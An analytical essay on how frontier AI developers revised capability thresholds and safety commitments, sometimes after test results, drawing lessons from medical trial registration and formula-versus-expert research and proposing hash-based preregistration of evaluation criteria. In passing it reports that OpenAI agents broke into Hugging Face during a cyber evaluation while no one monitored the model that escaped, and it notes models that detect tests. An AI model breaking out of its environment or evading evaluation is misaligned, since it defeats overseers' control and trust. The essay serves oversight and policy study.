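On 31 March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split its AI research threshold in two, one for the ability to automate entry-level research and one for the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. It dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed a model at the current one, so the tests for ASL-4 no longer had to be ready when the first ASL-3 model came out. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

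The second amendment, which took effect eight days before the release, narrowed the list of model thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop by excluding sophisticated insiders. Previously, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological threat came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft.

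That argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in October 2024, when Anthropic last rewrote the standard. By May 2025 Anthropic almost certainly had results for Opus 4. It may have noticed the problem only when it had to put the standard into practice, or it may have narrowed the standard because it couldn't comply in time, and the dates fit both explanations.

### What replaced saturated rule-out evaluations

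Anthropic had set aside its file-cleaning task for Opus 4 as saturated, and by February 2026 the problem affected its overall verdict on AI research as well as single tests. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate entry-level research, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic can assess models below the frontier by comparing them with a stronger model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance capabilities beyond the company's most capable model, and Anthropic made a similar comparison for Opus 5 two months later. This method takes little work, but it is only as reliable as the assessment of the stronger model, and it can't be used for the strongest model.

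Anthropic began publishing sabotage risk reports for its strongest models. These examine whether a model is likely to cause serious harm given its behaviour and safeguards, so the case for safety doesn't depend entirely on the model being unable to cause it. Version 3.0 of the policy, issued two weeks after the report on Opus 4.6, extended the idea, and Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering capabilities, safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it.

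These reports mostly state their verdicts in words rather than numbers. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic described the catastrophic risk from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. That seems an honest response to new evidence, but readers can't tell how many more incidents would raise the rating to the next level, or what Anthropic would then do.

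### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, dropped this unconditional promise. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

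Anthropic's reason is that if one developer stops and the others don't, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. A commitment to delay now applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead.
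- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unverifiable safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If every developer waits for proof that the others are safe before pausing, they could all carry on even though each would have preferred to stop.

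The policy still allows Anthropic to pause voluntarily. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November 2026 the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. A company can evidently slow down without a binding rule, but it also chooses when and for how long.

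The research centre GovAI gave version 3.0 a mixed review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### A twofold acceleration in AI progress

Under version 3.4, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would meet the AI research threshold. So would a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has several parts:

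1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.
2. This pace is also at least twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.
3. Automated research or engineering, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
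4. If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

Anthropic revised this definition twice in the five months after introducing it. The February wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could have meant doubling either the rate of progress in capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities. It called this a clarification, but the threshold is harder to meet under this reading, since doubling researchers' productivity may not double progress.

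The July revision excluded cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose the fastest past pace was 12 points a year on a capability index, and the pace would now be 5 without AI but is still 12 with it. AI has more than doubled the pace, but the threshold is not met because 12 is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may stay steady. Still, a company in this position would already depend on AI for most of its progress, which is itself a reason for closer oversight.

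A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses the AI research threshold, so changing that threshold's definition also affects when the commitments to delay apply and when heavily redacted Risk Reports require outside review.

### An estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the second revision took effect. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the report's conclusion that early indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2".

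METR examined the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. A baseline 2% lower would have put the factor above 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

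Anthropic was fairly confident that its faster progress in 2025 came mainly from factors other than AI. If so, the baseline for measuring a doubling should include the 2025 pace, which makes it harder to reach.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That estimate doesn't exclude a speed-up of 2 times, but by early November Anthropic had not designated any of its current models as over the threshold.

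According to thezvi's summary, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Because the interval extends both below and above 2, the estimate doesn't settle whether a limit of 2 was exceeded.

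The verdict therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, which it could hardly have done with this interval. Under version 3.4, the threshold counts as met "if we determine" that it is, so uncertainty alone no longer has any effect.

According to Zinner, Anthropic then judged in its 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, since the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. But if no existing model has met the threshold, it is unclear whether any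 counts as "highly capable".

Acting on a forecast is cautious, because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, but it is also hard to check. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify but argues that publishing the details would help other companies speed up. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic is considering further changes to the policy to preserve human control over AI development.

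### OpenAI's advisory group and competitor clause

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but left the main decisions to judgement. The Safety Advisory Group assesses both a model's capabilities and its safeguards.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing a high-risk one with suitable safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rating measured the risk left after safeguards, while the new one measures the model's ability before they are applied. OpenAI also removed political manipulation from the framework, to handle it through its terms of service and monitoring, but its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* lists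 harmful manipulation among its risk tiers.

The new framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

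The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can check whether it happened. The requirement to remain more protective than a rival is less demanding if the rival is careless. If the rival's filter stopped half of all attacks, OpenAI could lower its own filter's rate from 95% to 60% and still meet that requirement, though it would also have to judge that the overall risk had barely changed.

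OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the day after it published the framework, and its advisory group had judged both models to be below the High threshold. The company must therefore have had results for them when it published the framework, although it could have drafted the rules much earlier.

OpenAI began another revision after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this incident and early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI now requires a new kind of monitoring, which uses about 20% more computing power, for its most capable training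 runs. Axios reports that many research projects would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard.

These were emergency measures, announced along with the plan to rewrite the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* points out that the bigger test is whether the next version makes them permanent.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

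Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets an alert threshold some way below each of its "critical capability levels", the company's name for capability thresholds. When a model reaches the alert threshold, a successor might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google DeepMind judged it to be below the critical level and responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on safeguards.

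The guard bands in the second section allow for measurement error, but an alert band must also allow for progress between tests. If new models gain three points a month and the company tests every three months, the alert threshold should be at least nine points below the critical level. If progress doubles, the same threshold becomes too lax unless the company widens the gap to 18 points or tests twice as often.

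Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Its framework has a competitor clause too, under which the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### Sorting the changes

The last column of the table gives the timing relative to relevant test results or incidents.

| Date | Change | Direction | Before or after results |
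|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic: autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint | Loosened | After results for earlier models |
| October 2024 | Anthropic: longer test interval, no sixfold buffer | Loosened | After it had fallen short on both |
| October 2024 | Anthropic: affirmative case instead of fixed tests | Mixed | Unknown |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: threshold for state weapons programmes added | Tightened | Unknown |
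| March 2025 | Anthropic: next level's tests no longer due in advance | Loosened | Unknown |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: manipulation removed, competitor clause added | Loosened | Probably after |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: more insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Loosened | Probably after |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind: manipulation level added | Tightened | Unknown |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: new approach to ruling out AI research ability | Replaced because tests were saturated | After |
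| February 2026 | Anthropic: pledge to pause dropped | Loosened | After results for Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: "doubling" means progress, not productivity | Clarified, but harder to meet | Unknown |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: a separate oversight trust can demand outside review | Tightened | Unknown |
| May 2026 | Anthropic: threshold for novel weapons reworded | Clarified; direction unclear | Probably after; Opus 4.8's card came two days later |
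| July 2026 | Anthropic: steady progress can't meet the research threshold | Clarified, but harder to meet | Unknown |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: mandatory monitoring, framework rewrite announced | Tightened | After |

Of the eight changes that came after results or probably did, five loosened a requirement and one tightened one. This isn't strong evidence of bad faith, although it looks bad for the developers. Companies often add thresholds for dangers that no model is close to, so there are no relevant results yet. The sorting is also rough, and the changes differ greatly in importance.

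### The developers' case and the critics' case

The developers argue that they wrote their first thresholds before anyone knew how to measure the dangers. Anthropic writes that it still can't specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. If a company had to keep every early guess, it could spend its effort guarding against the wrong dangers. A unilateral pause might also let a less careful rival take the lead.

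Critics object that each company writes its own rules, judges its own compliance and can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and also propose changes to the policy. The board must approve those changes after consulting the oversight trust. Anthropic partly agrees with the critics, writing that outside bodies should ultimately decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

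If the science is too immature to tell how close a model is to a threshold, that could justify a wider safety buffer as easily as a more flexible rule, but Anthropic removed its buffer. Honest corrections of random mistakes should also tighten rules about as often as they loosen them. The developers can reply that their early guesses were deliberately cautious, in which case later corrections would mostly loosen the rules. To test that claim, someone would have to compare each old threshold with what is now known about the danger it covers.

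### Documents that could settle the timing

A public changelog shows when a change took effect, but the company may have decided on it months earlier. To find out what the company knew when it decided, a reviewer would need dated drafts of the amended clause, the board's approval records, and logs of when staff first saw each model's scores. For the May 2025 security change, the key dates are those of the first draft of the exclusion and the first results suggesting that Opus 4 might need ASL-3. For the July 2026 change, they are those of the first draft and the first internal estimate near 2.

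The companies hold nearly all these records but wouldn't have to publish them. Anthropic already plans to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and the reviewer could check the dates and report only the order of events.

Even a complete timeline would not show why a company changed a threshold. A company that changes one after a bad result may be correcting a mistake in the threshold, and a company that can forecast its next model's scores can loosen one before running any tests.

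## Evidence from medicine and psychology on fixed criteria

AI developers have made few release decisions in public, and nobody can say how many were wrong. Medicine and psychology have much longer records. Thousands of medical journals now have a stated policy of publishing a trial only if its researchers registered their plan beforehand, so others can compare the results with the plan. Psychologists have tested formulas against expert judgement since at least the 1950s.

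### Heart trials before and after registration

A clinical trial usually measures many things, such as blood pressure, heart attacks and deaths. The primary outcome is the one researchers use to judge whether the treatment worked, much like the measure in a pass-fail criterion. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers record their primary outcome, opened in 2000.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials published before and after 2000. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded all of them, and each tested a drug or dietary supplement against heart disease in adults. Null results were more common among the later trials, all of which researchers had registered before publication. None of the earlier trials had been registered in this way.

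| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Paper states its primary outcome | 23 | 25 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 60% | 64% |

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop (p = 0.0005). But registration and the date coincide completely in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop.

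One possible explanation for the trend is that the drugs already in use have improved. Suppose usual care halves the rate of heart attacks from 10% to 5%. A new drug that prevents a fifth of the remaining heart attacks now prevents one in every 100 patients instead of two, so a trial needs about twice as many people to detect the benefit. Kaplan and Irvin accept that improving care could account for some of the trend.

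Researchers may also have studied different questions in the later trials. NHLBI took a direct part in nearly 80% of those trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. The institute may have preferred to fund trials of treatments whose value was in doubt. The table is evidence against another explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos.

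Many of the 25 later trials probably registered partway through, because funding for 18 of them began before 2000, when the registry didn't exist. Registering partway through could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it is a weaker safeguard than fixing the outcome before the first patient enrols.

The paper's best evidence comes from the later trials alone. Of these 25 trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to call any such measure the primary outcome, up to 14 trials (56%) could have claimed success, almost the same share as before 2000. Some of those benefits may have been real, but a useless drug tested on 26 independent measures would have about a 48% chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one.

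Deaths from any cause are hard to redefine, and the change in this outcome was smaller. Five of the 24 earlier trials that reported deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the later trials, but this difference was not significant. The pattern is consistent with flexible outcomes having inflated the early success rate, though the numbers are too small to establish this. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

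### Registered reports in psychology

Preregistration limits what researchers can change, but a journal can still reject a paper because its result is dull. Registered reports prevent this by splitting peer review into two stages (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). In the first stage, before anyone knows the results, reviewers assess the question, methods and analysis plan, and the journal commits to publishing the paper.

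Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is implausible even without the comparison. If half of all hypotheses were true, and studies detected a true effect 80% of the time, about 43% of studies would give a positive result. To reach 96% honestly, nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study large enough to detect it. But psychology studies are notorious for being too small. Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* attributes this contradiction to researchers and journals under-reporting negative results.

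However, the 52-point gap does not isolate the effect of fixing criteria. Researchers may save the format for risky ideas or for repeating earlier findings they already doubt, and either would lower the success rate. More cautious researchers may also be more likely to choose it.

O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers. Hypotheses were still supported less often in the registered reports. The researchers behind the two sets of papers were similar in characteristics such as seniority and location, which makes differences between them a less likely explanation for the gap, although two equally senior researchers can differ a great deal in how careful they are. O'Mahony leaves the cause open.

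Registered reports limit both the researchers' choices and the journal's. A developer that fixes its criterion but publishes only the favourable verdicts adopts only the first limit, and nobody knows how much of the 52-point difference is due to that limit alone.

AI developers should face much the same temptation to switch outcomes as medical researchers, because a developer with dozens of test scores can choose among them much as a heart researcher can choose among dozens of measurements. But a weak test has opposite effects in the two fields. A small or careless drug trial will probably miss a real benefit that its researchers hope to find, whereas a careless rule-out evaluation helps the model pass. Fixing the measure in advance therefore helps prevent outcome switching in both fields, but AI developers can still get the result they want by running a weak test, an option drug researchers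 mostly lack.

### Checking published trials against their plans

Registration can't prevent outcome switching unless someone checks the registry. Over six weeks in late 2015, a team based mainly at Oxford compared every trial published in five leading medical journals with its plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes what the team found and how the journals responded when told.

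The team used a pre-trial protocol where one was public and a registry entry otherwise. They judged the trials against CONSORT, reporting guidelines that all the journals were listed as endorsing. Under CONSORT, researchers may change an outcome after a trial has started if they declare and explain the change. The team therefore objected only to undeclared changes, and wrote to the journal about each trial that had any.

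| Journal | Trials | With a public protocol | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters needed | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 86% | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 54% | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 13% | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0% | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0% | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| All five | 67 | 43% | 76% | 58 | 23 |

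Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed correcting, but this sounds worse than it is because leaving out one minor outcome was enough to count. Thirteen trials (19%) had the more serious failure of omitting a primary outcome altogether. The trials also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without declaring them.

Journals whose trials had public protocols reported more of the primary outcomes correctly. Publishing the protocol may keep researchers honest, but the comparison covers only five journals, two of them with a handful of trials. Registry entries can also be vaguer than protocols, so some of the pattern may come from the documents the team had to work with.

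### How the journals answered

The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days, and left the researchers to reply. *Annals* and the *BMJ* put the letters they received online immediately.

The *New England Journal*'s editors argued that interested readers could compare the paper with the plan. This comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* considered errors in a registry entry more a matter for the registry. Both journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the same papers included unplanned ones.

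The editors of *Annals* made a better argument, that in their experience planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor or wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". AI developers make the same good case for flexibility, but it doesn't justify leaving a change unreported. The letters asked for a one-sentence label on any changed outcome.

Checking a paper against its plan also takes more expertise than it seems to. In one rebuttal, the *New England Journal*'s editors insisted that a paper had reported an outcome that was in fact missing, because they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The Oxford team also made mistakes, but in its paper it acknowledged only two among 756 discrepancies. The team had published all its coding sheets, so anyone could look for more.

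### Whether registration stops switching

The COMPare trials were not unusual. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) reviewed 89 articles that had made similar checks, almost all in medicine. It pooled the results for 6,314 studies and estimated that 29% to 37% had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. For secondary outcomes, the range was 50% to 75%.

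These estimates mix declared changes with undeclared ones, because most of the articles did not separate them. They also vary widely, and by the review's estimate, anywhere from 10% to 68% of the studies in another group would have a primary-outcome discrepancy. More recent articles did not report noticeably fewer discrepancies than older ones.

*Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) examined 285 trials on digestive and liver disease and found a major discrepancy in 76 (27%). The most common kind, in 32 trials, was a change in when the researchers measured the outcome. In 21 trials the registered outcome was missing from the paper, and in 13 a secondary outcome had become a primary one. A change in timing can matter as much as a change in what is measured, because a drug may work at three months but not at twelve. Changing the number of attempts allowed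 per question can similarly affect the result of an AI evaluation.

Outcome switching seems to favour results that researchers like. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined how switching affected statistical significance, and it favoured significant results in half of the trials. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a study of stroke trials in which omitted outcomes tended to be associated with negative findings and added outcomes with positive findings.

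There is some evidence that registration does little unless somebody compares the plan with the report. Sixteen of the 89 articles in the 2023 review used documents other than registry entries, such as applications to ethics boards, and found discrepancies about as often as the rest. If making a plan public were enough to keep researchers to it, one would expect public registrations to show fewer discrepancies, although sixteen articles are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The review also found weak evidence that papers match the latest version of a registration better than the original, which suggests that some researchers edit the plan to fit the paper.

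The claim goes too far in one respect, because nobody knows how much switching there would have been without registration. Before registries, outsiders could seldom count it. The heart trials are also evidence against the claim, although NHLBI was closely involved in most of the later ones, so the registry entry was not the only thing keeping those researchers to the plan.

Comparing a study's registration with its paper is not always enough. The 2023 review mentions a trial in which medical journals sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, and this made no detectable difference. Reviewers may not use the information, and editors may not act on it. Someone needs to be assigned to check, with several hours to do it and the power to delay publication.

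AI safety is further behind. Many places legally require trials to be registered, while most AI developers choose how much of a test plan to publish, if they publish one at all. xAI, for example, did not explain how it had modified its honesty test for Grok 4.20. A team doing COMPare's work for AI would often have no published plan to check the results against.

### Formulas against experts

Medical registration deals with people who change a rule, while a separate line of research examines whether they should follow one at all. That research began with the psychologist Paul Meehl, who distinguished two ways of making predictions from information. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines both. In clinical prediction, people weigh the evidence informally and sometimes discuss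 it, as doctors do in a case conference. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer.

The clinical method differs from using an equation in how people combine information, whatever its source. A psychiatrist's rating of a patient's mood can be an input to an equation. By this definition, a committee that weighs "the totality of available evidence" about a model is using the clinical method, even if all the evidence is numerical.

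*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared expert judgement with mechanical prediction. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal.

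Formulas usually do at least as well as experts, so saying that they beat experts is a little too strong. They are also cheaper and give the same answer every time. Grove and Meehl found no obvious pattern in the few cases where experts did better, and attributed those cases to chance and to the experts having had more information than the formula.

Across reviews of this kind, people seem to be good at collecting information and worse at combining it. That fits some of what happened in AI testing, where it took a person to notice that Xun's detector had never triggered. But it isn't clear that whoever notices such a fact should also decide how much it matters.

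### The broken-leg objection

The best-known objection to formulas comes from Meehl himself. If an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor says he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick with the equation. It has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

Defenders of formulas usually accept the example but reply that experts find exceptions like the broken leg too often. In an illustration with invented numbers, the equation predicts on each of 1,000 evenings that the professor will go out, and it is right on 900. On 20 of the other 100, he has an injury that his doctor knows about. If she overrides the equation only on those 20 evenings, the number of correct predictions rises from 900 to 920. But if she also overrides it on 60 other evenings because he sounded tired, and the equation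 would have been right on about 55 of them, the total falls to about 870, which is worse than using the equation alone.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, an expert's overrides help only when the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks out, which is hard to do when the rule is usually right.

Safety verdicts are different because the two errors are not equally bad. If a false pass is L times as bad as a false fail, a model should be stopped whenever the chance that it is unacceptable exceeds 1/(1 + L), which is about 1% when L = 100. An expert then needs only a well-founded 1% suspicion to hold back a model that passed, but must be about 99% sure that a model that failed is acceptable before releasing it.

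The broken-leg objection is therefore much stronger for overrides that add caution. Anthropic added caution when it applied safeguards to Opus 4 despite a passing score, while xAI did the opposite when it released Grok Code Fast 1 despite a failing score. This doesn't prove that either decision was right. The calculation also assumes that experts' probabilities are informative, and a nervous expert can report a 1% suspicion about almost any model.

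### Rules with no past cases behind them

Researchers in Meehl's tradition mostly derived their formulas from cases with known outcomes. They took hundreds of patients, recorded who relapsed, and chose the weights that would have predicted relapse best. The AI thresholds in use were not set this way. Anthropic based its limit of 2.8 times on its threat modelling, not on a record of which models had helped somebody build a weapon.

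A threshold of that sort is itself an expert judgement, made earlier and with less information. When a company overrides it, the company replaces one judgement with another, and the 136 studies don't show which is likely to be better. The argument for the earlier judgement has to rest on incentives, because the people who made it did not yet know which verdict would suit them.

More experience hopefully won't supply the missing outcomes soon, since those outcomes are catastrophes. If developers had released 50 comparable models without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate would still be about 6%, which is too high to be reassuring. Developers also couldn't use that record to learn which test scores predict a catastrophe, because a formula has to be fitted to data that include failures.

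Models also change between tests. Next year's patients will probably resemble this year's, so a formula fitted to one group should work tolerably on the next. A new AI model may have better tools, have a longer memory or be better at detecting tests, so a score that indicated danger in its predecessor may mean something else. Developers can also train a model on material close to the test, which has few parallels in medical testing.

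A lack of outcomes does not make expert judgement more reliable, because experts learn from outcomes too, and those who assess catastrophic risk have never found out whether they were right. They also have a greater stake in the result than the experts in most of these studies, who had no product to ship. Without outcomes, a fixed rule loses its proven advantage in accuracy, but it still leads to the same verdict on the same evidence, whoever applies it.

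The older research applies more directly to common harms. A developer that releases several models a year can find out within weeks how often each one gives harmful replies in ordinary use. It could predict these rates with a formula fitted to its pre-release scores, have its safety committee predict them too, and count how often each came closer. This would take perhaps a few dozen releases, or fewer from each developer if they pooled their records, and would at least provide evidence from AI instead of relying on studies of doctors.

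## Ways to stop a criterion moving after the results

In medicine, registering a trial plan seems to do little unless somebody compares it with the published report. AI developers who want outsiders to trust a verdict therefore have to make that kind of comparison possible. Outsiders need a dated copy of the criterion that nobody can edit unnoticed, and some reason to believe the date is earlier than the results.

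The simplest method is to preregister the criterion on a public third-party site, such as the Open Science Framework. Readers can then see what changed, as they could with the addendum to *Safety Under Scaffolding*. This doesn't work if the entry is too vague for readers to tell whether the criterion changed. It is also awkward for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a complete criterion may include questions that the developer has to keep secret.

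### A fingerprint and a date

A developer can use a cryptographic hash to fix a criterion before the test while keeping it secret until afterwards. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters, and changing a limit in the file from 5% to 7% produces a completely different hash. The developer can publish the hash before the test and the file afterwards, and anyone can check that they match.

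To cheat, the developer would need two different criteria with the same hash. Finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, which would take a machine that tries a billion billion files per second around ten trillion years.

A hash contains no date, so it needs a timestamp from someone independent. PRML, a proposal from a small Estonian company called Falsify, combines the two. Its funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors back projects, describes the procedure:

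1. Before the test, the developer fills in nine fields in a text file. The file has a canonical format, so the same content always gives the same hash.
2. A program calculates the file's SHA-256 hash.
3. An independent authority signs the hash together with the current time, under a standard called RFC 3161. The developer can also enter the hash in Rekor, a public log.
4. After the test, anyone can run a checking program on their own computer. It returns "pass", "fail" or "tampered".

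PRML's author says that none of this proves the result is correct, only that "the bar was locked first". Even that is slightly overstated, because a timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, but not that the test came later. A developer could run the test on Monday, write a criterion to fit the score on Tuesday, timestamp it, and announce the result on Friday as if the test had just finished. The author acknowledges that PRML can't yet tie a criterion to evidence from the run it applies to, and is trying to raise $13,000 to build that link.

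A hash also can't show whether the developer discarded an earlier run or registered more than one criterion. Someone could timestamp five files with limits from 3% to 7% and later reveal whichever one suits the score. A public registry that lists every hash a developer has submitted for a model would expose this, unless the developer used several names. Neither the hash nor the timestamp shows whether the limit is sensible.

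An outside evaluator can close some of these gaps by releasing the test questions only after receiving the timestamped hash, so the developer can't have run that test beforehand. The developer could still have practiced on similar questions, so it may know roughly what score to expect.

### Locking the prompts and scripts

Someone can also move a criterion without changing its wording, by changing the program that applies it. Zhang (2026) tried to prevent this in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* by locking the scripts too. The study tested whether models could work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds from plain descriptions. In one, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration. Three models had five trials in each of three worlds.

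For each world, Zhang put the predictions, pass-fail criteria, exact prompts and grading scripts into one file before generating any real data. The file's header contained its hash, and a tag marked the locked version in git, a system that records every change to a set of files. Whenever anyone saved a change to the project, a program recalculated the hash and rejected the change if the result no longer matched the header.

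The results illustrate why this was worth doing. In the force-and-speed world, a model had to get the physics right and state its rules without redundancy or padding.

| Model | Trials with the physics right | Trials that passed overall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Anyone free to drop the second requirement after seeing these numbers could have chosen whether GPT-5.5 or Claude came first.

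The lock protects well against careless edits, but Zhang goes too far in describing it as making this kind of drift impossible. Whoever edits the file can also update the hash in its header, and the owner of a git project can move a tag or rewrite the history before anyone else has a copy. The lock would also need an outside timestamp to convince a stranger that the criterion hadn't moved.

The file also fixed the threshold for human review. Two AI models judged every output, and if they disagreed on more than 25% of them, a person would settle the disputed cases. This rule has the same gap as rereading only the flagged replies, because nobody checks the cases where both judges made the same mistake.

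### Sealed tests, blind grading and outside verdicts

A sealed test set, which the evaluator keeps private, stops developers from training on the questions or rehearsing the test until they get the verdict they want. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter, summarises a theoretical paper's argument that randomised private tests would also push developers to build broad ability instead of preparing for a known test.

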